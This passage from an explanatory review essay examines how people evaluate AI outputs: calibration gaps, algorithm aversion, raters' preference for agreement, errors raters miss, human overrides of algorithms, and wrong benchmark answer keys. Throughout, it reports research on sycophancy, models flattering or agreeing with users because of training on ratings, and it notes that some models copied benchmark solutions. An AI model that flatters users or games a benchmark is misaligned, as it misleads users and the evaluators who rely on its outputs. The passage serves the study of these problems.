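Other experiments have found similar results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's. That experiment is about choices, not accuracy, but it suggests that projection isn't limited to GPT-3.5 or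 to mathematics.

### Do people expect too much of models?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the "calibration gap", the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them overestimate it more. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence.

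In other experiments, people expected too little of AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants underestimated ChatGPT on hard problems, and people who judged ages from photographs underestimated the AI's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues' participants read a fluent explanation, which may have made a particular answer seem better than they would have expected from the model in general.

Older research suggested that people give up on machines too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants chose whether to bet on a person's forecasts or a statistical algorithm's, for example about how well MBA students would do. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person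 who makes the same mistake.

Later studies have not always found this. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (2023), participants chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. They cared about returns, showed no strong preference for either and did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after a mistake. They were slow to switch to the algorithm, but this was because they couldn't tell skill from luck. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

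These later studies make it hard to treat algorithm aversion as a general trait of evaluators, though they used different tasks and so don't show that the original result was wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could explain some of the conflicting results, since it makes people too pessimistic after some outputs and too optimistic after others.

### A graduate problem and a miscount

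Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an exam from an MBA course but couldn't count how many times "r" appears in "strawberry".

An evaluator who judges the model as she would a person would think less of its mathematical ability after the miscount. Suppose she starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. If strong mathematicians solve half of such problems and weak ones solve 1 per cent, the solution raises the odds that the model is strong to 50 to 1. If strong mathematicians miscount letters 1 per cent of the time and weak ones 10 per cent, the miscount lowers those odds to 5 to 1. But if a model's counting has nothing to do with its mathematics, the odds should stay at 50 to 1.

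There may well be no connection. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so counting letters can be hard for them in a way that it isn't for people. The evaluator can't tell from two outputs whether this is the explanation, but she can run further tests.

| Possible conclusion | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The miscount was a slip | Ask the same question in several new conversations | The model usually counts correctly |
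| The model has trouble with letters in particular | Try other words, then other easy tasks | It fails mostly on letters |
| The model is unreliable on easy questions | Try many kinds of easy question | It makes mistakes on many of them |
| The model had memorised the solution | Change the problem so that the known solution no longer works | It gives the known solution anyway |
| The evaluator marked an answer wrongly | Recount the letters and have a colleague check the solution | One of her marks was wrong |

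More than one of these can be true, and a single test may not settle the matter. A model may fail the altered problem, for instance, because the new version is harder. The answer it gives is more informative than whether it is correct, because repeating a solution that no longer works suggests memory, while a new but flawed attempt doesn't. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) recommends testing generalisation with new versions of familiar tasks, tasks that have a new structure, and tasks where the remembered answer differs from the one the rules give.

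Anyone can also verify the miscount in seconds, whereas checking the graduate solution may take an hour. An evaluator who is unsure whether the solution is correct will probably give too much weight to the error she is sure about.

### What these studies leave out

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who saw few outputs. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers also told them whether each answer was correct. Evaluators usually have to judge correctness themselves, and any errors they make will give them a false impression of the model.

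Few studies follow experienced evaluators as they learn. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) gave participants 40 rounds of share-price forecasting, with feedback and an algorithm that was right 70 per cent of the time. Professional evaluators may grade thousands of outputs. They could learn a model's weaknesses much better than these participants did, or keep expecting weaknesses that a newer version no longer has.

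*Position* (2024), a paper on claims about artificial general intelligence, argues that AI experts, too, are tempted to interpret opaque systems by analogy with people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers about the same mistake. A person who can define metaphor can usually recognise one, but a model may define it perfectly and then fail to pick out the metaphors in a text. An evaluator who tested only the definition would have no reason to expect that failure.

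## Whether raters favour outputs that agree with them

In most of the experiments so far, people judged whether a model's answer was correct. Raters who produce training data usually answer a vaguer question, such as which of two outputs is better. A rater may prefer an output because it is true, because it is pleasant to read or because it agrees with her, and her rating looks the same in each case.

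### How ratings become training

In RLHF, raters first compare pairs of outputs. Developers then train a reward model, also called a preference model, to predict which output raters will prefer. It gives each output a score, and in the usual version the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Finally, the developers train the main model to produce outputs that score highly.

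Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer Venus to the question about the nearest planet, and 40 per cent prefer Mercury. The reward model learns to score Venus about 0.4 higher. A model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would say Venus every time, even though only 60 per cent of raters preferred it. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, which makes the effect less extreme in practice, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong habit in the model. The habit may also spread to other topics. If raters regularly mark down true but unwelcome answers, the model can learn to avoid correcting people.

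Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when they don't deserve it.

### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a source of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. From these features, they predicted the crowdworkers' choices with 71 per cent accuracy.

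Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

The same researchers had the preference model behind Claude 2 pick the best of up to 32 responses to each prompt. Choosing from more responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but reduced them more when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the preference model's input. Some kinds of sycophancy did increase while Claude 2 was being trained with its preference model. But the model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so ratings can't fully explain its sycophancy.

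If a user's claim is right, the better response will often agree with it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to label the claims in three preference datasets with categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and to score how far each response agreed with the user. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgements matched those of most human labellers 92 per cent of the time.

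The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
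| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most comparisons, the two responses agreed with the user equally. When they differed, raters chose the one that agreed more about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment (calculated from the published shares).

Part of this preference seems to be a preference for correct outputs. In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement less when a factual claim was contested than when it was valid. When a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, the preference for agreement nearly disappeared in HH-RLHF and reversed in Community Alignment, but it was just as strong in Chatbot Arena. Some of these figures may rest on little more than 100 pairs, in which case chance alone could shift them by ten points or more.

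Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their raters had different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public comparing answers to their own prompts, so they often believe the mistaken claims in those prompts. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. If this explanation is right, people favour agreement most when the belief is their own. As the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 8 to 16 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 13 to 3 in HH-RLHF.

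Raters may also be rewarding politeness. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Sycophancy can arise without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an automated judge's scores, using grading criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests three families of models after every stage of training to find out how much each stage contributes. The starting point is hard to measure, though, because only 15 to 48 per cent of the models' responses before any of these stages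 were coherent and relevant enough to compare, against over 90 per cent for most later versions.

### Ratings of chatbots that disagree

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on quarrels between people, varying whether the AI agreed with the person rating it. In one study, 804 participants read about a dispute in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then saw an AI response that either supported the narrator or sided with the community. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

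In both studies, participants rated the quality of the supportive responses about 9 per cent higher, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the supportive AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the first study, participants gave higher ratings to the response that the community would have called wrong.

The effect was about the same size whether participants were discussing their own conflict or imagining themselves in someone else's. This is some evidence against the idea that raters favour agreement mainly when their own beliefs are at stake. A rater who is asked to take the user's side may also want the user to be right.

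People also seem to see disagreement as a sign of bias. Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them and saw those chatbots as unbiased, but they saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes a first experiment in which people discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, instructed to question them, or given no special instructions. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The third experiment separated facts from validation, so some chatbots gave facts for or against a participant's view while others merely agreed or disagreed. It was the one-sided facts that made people more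 extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable.

Participants were right to call the challenging chatbot biased, since it was instructed to question whatever they believed. But the agreeing chatbot was just as one-sided, and they didn't notice. The researchers also recruited a fairly even mix of Democrats and Republicans, so an answer in favour of gun control could seem fair to one participant and slanted to the next. If a developer asks raters to flag politically biased outputs, the flags may mostly record which outputs the raters disagree with. A panel drawn largely from one side would then train the model to favour that side, even though the developer wanted it to be neutral.

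Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one can't show whether people reward agreement or punish disagreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. If raters only dislike being contradicted, a developer could try training the model to deliver corrections more gently, but if they like being told they are right, they will prefer flattery even to a neutral answer.

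### Errors that raters miss

Accurate outputs could still get higher overall ratings if raters noticed errors and cared about them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in model outputs and another to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less.

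The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. As a check on attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, which don't depend on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then mark errors to match. An output that contradicts a rater's beliefs might also make a bad first impression and lead the rater to report errors it doesn't contain, though the experiment didn't test this.

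In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive outputs. They also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in cautious outputs, apparently because those outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

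Raters may therefore give a hesitant but correct output a worse mark for accuracy than a confident mistake. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive. The models date from 2023, and the researchers concede that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased. A reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to favour confidence.

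Specialists can overlook plausible errors too. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which three evaluators judged four chatbots' answers over three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 prompts. Two analysts judged the same answers and then studied the evaluators' comments. All five were academics on the research team. The last round's prompts mentioned things that don't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes to it. None of the evaluators reported this contradiction, though some might reasonably have treated the list as helpful background on UNESCO's other work.

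The evaluators tended to give credit for longer answers and more references, even when the references were irrelevant. They also judged answers against their own knowledge. One prompt asked which public health problem had stained the 2024 Olympics, and an evaluator complained that the answer named only one when there had been several.

The study had only three evaluators and no comparison group, so it can show that experienced people miss such errors but not how often. The paper's text also discusses DeepSeek and LeChat, while its overview table lists Claude and CoPilot in their place.

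### When an automatic assessment conflicts with a rater's score

Some developers give raters an automatic assessment to help them catch errors. The assessment is itself a model output, and it can contradict what the rater has already decided.

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, asked five people to rate 100 lines of AI-written dialogue from 1 to 5. The raters then saw a list of the problems GPT-4 had found in each line, but not GPT-4's score, and could change their own scores. The correlation between their scores and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82, and agreement among the raters rose from 0.75 to 0.86. They changed scores only where GPT-4 had listed a problem, and mostly lowered them.

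Raters left the other scores alone, so they were probably responding to the list rather than just having second thoughts. But they may have been correcting their own oversights or deferring to GPT-4, and either would bring their scores closer to its score. The rise in agreement doesn't show which happened, because all five raters had read the same list.

In a separate check, people judged 86 per cent of GPT-4's problem detections correct. If that figure is accurate, even a rater who believed every item on the list would usually have been right to lower her score. But the people doing the check had also seen GPT-4's judgement before giving their own, so they too may have deferred to it.

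Researchers would need to include some false criticisms to distinguish correction from deference. Suppose 80 of the listed problems are real and 20 are invented. One rater lowers her score for 60 of the real problems and 2 of the invented ones, and another lowers hers for 60 and 15. Both respond equally well to real problems, but the second rater is mostly trusting the list. A fair test would also include lists that wrongly praise an output, since a list of only faults gives raters little reason to raise a score.

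An earlier study, *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), had mixed results. Participants edited a draft evaluation by GPT-3.5 instead of revising scores of their own. When the draft conflicted with the majority view of people who had worked without one, editors changed it to match that view in 20 of 47 cases for long answers to questions, 5 of 11 for a varied set of instructions, and only 4 of 35 for short stories.

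Li and colleagues conclude that people mostly follow their own preferences. The story results are hard to reconcile with this, because the editors nearly always kept a conflicting assessment or changed it to another that didn't match the majority. However, stories have no correct score, so the editors may have found the draft assessment reasonable.

The result was the opposite in mathematics. GPT-3.5 rated almost every solution as correct, including the wrong ones, and its overall scores had no correlation with those of people working alone. After people edited its drafts, the correlation rose to 0.67, so they evidently didn't defer to it much when they could check the working themselves. This suggests that automatic assessments influence raters most when raters have the least to check them against, which is also when mistakes in the assessments are hardest to find.

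### How to separate agreement from truth and politeness

Preference datasets rarely record what the rater believed before reading the responses. Researchers instead measure whether a response agrees with the user, who may not be the rater. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two responses to a misconception, one that corrected it and one that argued for it convincingly. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. As the researchers point out, they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes may show only that they couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one.

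A preference for fuller answers can also look like a preference for agreement, and this accounts for much of the apparent preference for sycophancy in the preference model behind Claude 2. The model favoured the sycophantic response over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, but usually favoured the correction when it came with an explanation. Even then, it chose the sycophantic response almost half the time for the hardest misconceptions.

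A better experiment would use questions with known answers and two plausible options. Raters would first give their own answer and their confidence in it. Each would then rate the quality of a response arguing for one of the two options, chosen at random. In these invented results, raters score responses from 1 to 7 and give higher scores both to those that agree with them and to those that are correct.

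| Rater's own answer | Response is right | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.7 (agrees) | 4.1 (disagrees) |
| Wrong | 4.7 (disagrees) | 5.1 (agrees) |

On average, raters score responses that agree with them 1.0 point higher than those that disagree (5.4 versus 4.4), and right responses 0.6 points higher than wrong ones (5.2 versus 4.6).

These effects can't be separated without a record of the raters' own answers. If 80 per cent of the raters know the right answer, right responses average 5.5 and wrong ones 4.3. The 1.2-point difference makes raters look twice as sensitive to truth as they are, because most of them know the right answer and are rewarding responses for agreeing with them.

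When most raters are right, their preference for outputs that agree with them does little harm to training, because it favours correct answers. It does harm on questions like the one about the nearest planet, where most people may share the same wrong answer. In the table, raters who are wrong prefer the wrong response by 0.4 points. If they are the majority, the reward model may well learn to score that response higher too, and collecting more ratings from similar people won't help.

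Under the switching rule, some preference for agreement is reasonable, so researchers should compare the size of that preference with how often raters are right at each level of confidence. Raters who are right 60 per cent of the time give their own beliefs too much weight if they mark down disagreement as heavily as raters who are right 95 per cent of the time.

The researchers could separate the effect of agreement from that of politeness by writing each response in two versions, one that opens by acknowledging the rater's view and one that doesn't. They could vary assertiveness and length in the same way, and add a neutral response that sets out both options without choosing. Half of the raters could judge responses to their own stated belief, and the other half could judge responses to a stranger's. Raters should also rate accuracy, bias and overall quality separately, preferably on different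 outputs so that one rating doesn't influence the next.

The design could also measure whether the responses people like are useful to them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes such an experiment, with four versions of an assistant ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. In one task, participants receive feedback on their writing, and the researchers examine the participants' revisions, the quality of the final text, and their opinions of the assistant.

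Recording a first answer can itself affect raters, so the researchers could collect the answers a week earlier, among many unrelated questions. They could also give some raters the responses without asking for an answer at all. If those raters give contradicting responses noticeably higher marks on average, asking for an answer has made the other raters more stubborn.

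## Overridden scores and corrected answer keys in practice

People usually have more to lose by being wrong in ordinary work than in an experiment. Experimenters know the right answers, though, while in ordinary work often nobody finds out who was right. Researchers have still learned something from records of professionals who can override an algorithm's score or recommendation, and from cases where benchmark authors discovered that a model was right to contradict their answer key.

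### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the people involved. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

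After the launch, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from wrong information. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. Workers could open the records themselves, so they didn't depend on the faulty queries. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that the tool should have displayed and compared them with the scores workers saw and what the workers did.

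Workers investigated 66 per cent of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66 per cent includes the mislabelled calls, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly labelled calls is somewhat larger than nine points.

Workers also compensated for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They responded less to scores that were too high, with a clear difference only at the top of the scale.

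The recalculated score is itself an algorithm's estimate of risk, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at whether social workers decided to offer families services after an investigation. In the same 11 to 15 range, families received services in more than half of the investigated calls with an underestimated score, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This supports the workers' decisions to investigate. The check can reveal needless investigations, but it cannot reveal wrongly dismissed reports, because nobody visits those families and the records contain no sign of the mistake.

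A worker who never looked at the score, and judged only from the call and the records, would produce much the same pattern, because the recalculated score comes from those records. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the workers recognised wrong scores. Some workers must have used the tool, since workers investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk calls after its launch, up from 58 per cent, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. But after the launch they investigated these calls about equally often however low the displayed score was, so they may have given the score little weight when the other evidence was alarming.

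Having another source of information probably protected the workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also suspect that if the tool had displayed its inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. A rater who sees only a model's answer and its supporting argument is closer to the second situation.

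### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decide whether to release defendants before trial. They see two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, which they often override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* whether these overrides make the decisions more accurate. The city suits this question because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new offense.

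A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict it equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that group with the 80 per cent the algorithm rated safest. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however lenient the judge is, so any difference must come from disagreement about who is risky.

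However, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 80, but ten of them are people the judge detained. Nine of the other 70 committed misconduct. If none of the ten would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 11 per cent (9 / 80), and if all of them would have, it is 24 per cent (19 / 80). The judge's rate of 15 per cent could therefore be better or worse than the algorithm's. When the researchers applied such extreme assumptions to the real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

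They narrowed this range by relying on the roughly random assignment of defendants to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80 per cent see a misconduct rate of 10 per cent, and judges who release 90 per cent see a rate of 12 per cent. If the trend continues, the algorithm would have had a rate of 14 per cent if it had released everyone in the group.

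By this method, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by picking their overrides at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the average rate.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a supervisor couldn't have told them apart by counting disagreements. They also had similar amounts of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely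 to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These results depend on the trend continuing beyond the release rates the researchers could observe, although other ways of estimating it gave similar answers. They also depend on judges caring only about misconduct, as the law requires. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang later found, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

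In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied cases in which some bail judges received a recommendation and others didn't. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes what judges stand to lose from certain decisions. A release that goes badly is presumably easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it. Evaluators who have to justify every disagreement with a model might agree with it for similar reasons, without believing it is right.

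### Why the overrides look good in one study and bad in the other

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers override wrong scores more often than right ones, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' overrides improve the results overall. Both findings could be true of the same people. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If people override 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the right ones, they are somewhat able to spot errors, but they make 40 good overrides and 270 bad ones.

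The algorithms' errors also differed. In Allegheny County, a fault corrupted the algorithm's information, but workers could still read the correct information elsewhere. The bail algorithm was working as intended, and its errors were mostly failures to predict what people would do. To do better, a judge had to have relevant information that the algorithm lacked and give it the right weight. Under the switching rule, a judge should override the algorithm only in cases where she is more reliable, and most of the judges apparently misjudged which cases those were.

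Nobody recorded what the workers or judges thought before they saw the algorithm's assessment, so neither study can count beneficial and harmful switches.

Evidence from other professions is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm made worse hires. They also cite work by Finkelstein and colleagues showing that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more about medication.

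### When the answer key is wrong

A mistake in an answer key looks like a weakness in the models, because software marks their correct outputs as failures. When models fail most questions anyway, a few faulty questions are hard to notice.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model has to fix a fault in a program, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after three experts independently reviewed each problem. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

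OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked whether additional faults had been fixed, although the description did not mention them.

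That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, so the leading models would have had little room left to improve.

Some outputs were surprising in the opposite way, such as GPT-5.2's solutions to 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning referred to a later release of the software, which contained a feature that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All of them could reproduce specific details of some problems or their solutions, so they had apparently seen that material during training. OpenAI had good reason to discount GPT-5.2's successes because it had a specific explanation other than exceptional ability or unexpectedly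 easy problems, and had tested it.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers use the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which software examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the software's analysis, which should limit anchoring. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

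The best models had already scored 80.3 per cent on those tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, solving every sound one would give a score of only 70 per cent, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests that accept incomplete solutions could explain some of these passes. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found. Copying could explain other passes, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

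Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems, even though mathematical answers seem less open to dispute. FrontierMath consists of very difficult problems, some at research level, written and checked by mathematicians. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The notice gave no reason for the AI-assisted review. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

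Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. Scores from a faulty answer key can therefore show reasonably well which model is better, even if they are a poor measure of how good each model is.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Six months later, the company FutureHouse, which had used its own AI research agent and independent experts, reported that published research contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers to the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

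According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos blames the question selection process, which the authors designed so that the leading models of the time would fail.

Keeping only the questions that models fail is meant to select difficult questions, but it also selects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer. If models match the submitted answer on 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions but on almost none of the faulty ones, this rule keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong answers rises from 5 to about 21 per cent.

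In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. Outside experts judged each question and answer, and several models tried each question eight times. The researchers treated strong disagreement between the models and the key as a warning sign, but left the decision to their own experts. Two teams of experts independently proposed a correction for each question that could be repaired. The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Listing a question as uncertain lets benchmark authors avoid accepting or rejecting a contradicting output when they can't tell whether it is right.

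Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other items hardly changed, roughly a quarter of the items must have had such an error, which is close to FutureHouse's estimate.

The rise in scores is weaker evidence for the corrections than it looks. Models' answers helped the researchers decide which items to question, and model-generated proposals could contribute to the corrections, so models' answers would probably match the new key more often even if some of the changes were wrong. A better test would be to have experts who hadn't seen any model's answer choose between the old and new keys.

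### Who started the reviews, and what they could miss

The audits differed in how much they were guided by disagreement with models and in who made the final decisions. The dates of the FrontierMath versions come from systems-analysis.ru.

| Benchmark | Role of models' outputs | Who decided | How long the faults lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Stalled scores prompted the audit, which covered often-failed problems | At least six engineers per problem, then another team | 18 months |
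| SWE-bench Pro | Software used models' attempts to flag tasks | Five engineers per task; separately, AI agents and a researcher | At least eight months |
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review flagged problems; its trigger is not public | Human reviewers | About 15 months for the main set, 11 for the hardest problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Models' answers served as evidence after outsiders had reported errors | Experts | Six months to the first audit, 13 to the revised version |

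Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified before publication, but many faults came to light only after models had repeatedly failed the same problems. These failures seem to have given reviewers a reason to reread questions they would otherwise have assumed were sound.

Reviewers who check only the questions that a model is marked wrong on will miss every wrong key that matches the model's answer. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. A model answers 400 of the other 450 correctly. On the 50 with wrong keys, it gives the true answer 40 times and matches the wrong key ten times. It is right on 440 questions, or 88 per cent, but its official score is 410, or 82 per cent. An audit of the questions it was marked wrong on corrects 40 keys and raises its score to 450, or 90 per cent. That is two points too high, because the ten remaining wrong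 keys all match this model's answers. A better model that answers those ten questions correctly will be marked wrong on them and lose two points.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed. It reported no comparison sample of problems that o3 usually solved, so the 59.4 per cent can't be applied to the rest of the set. A developer also benefits when reviewers discard questions that its own model fails. But OpenAI reported that some of its own model's successes weren't genuine, which makes simple self-interest a less likely explanation for its findings. Reviewers could guard against both problems by checking a random sample of passes as carefully as they check failures.

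### Three scores for the same model

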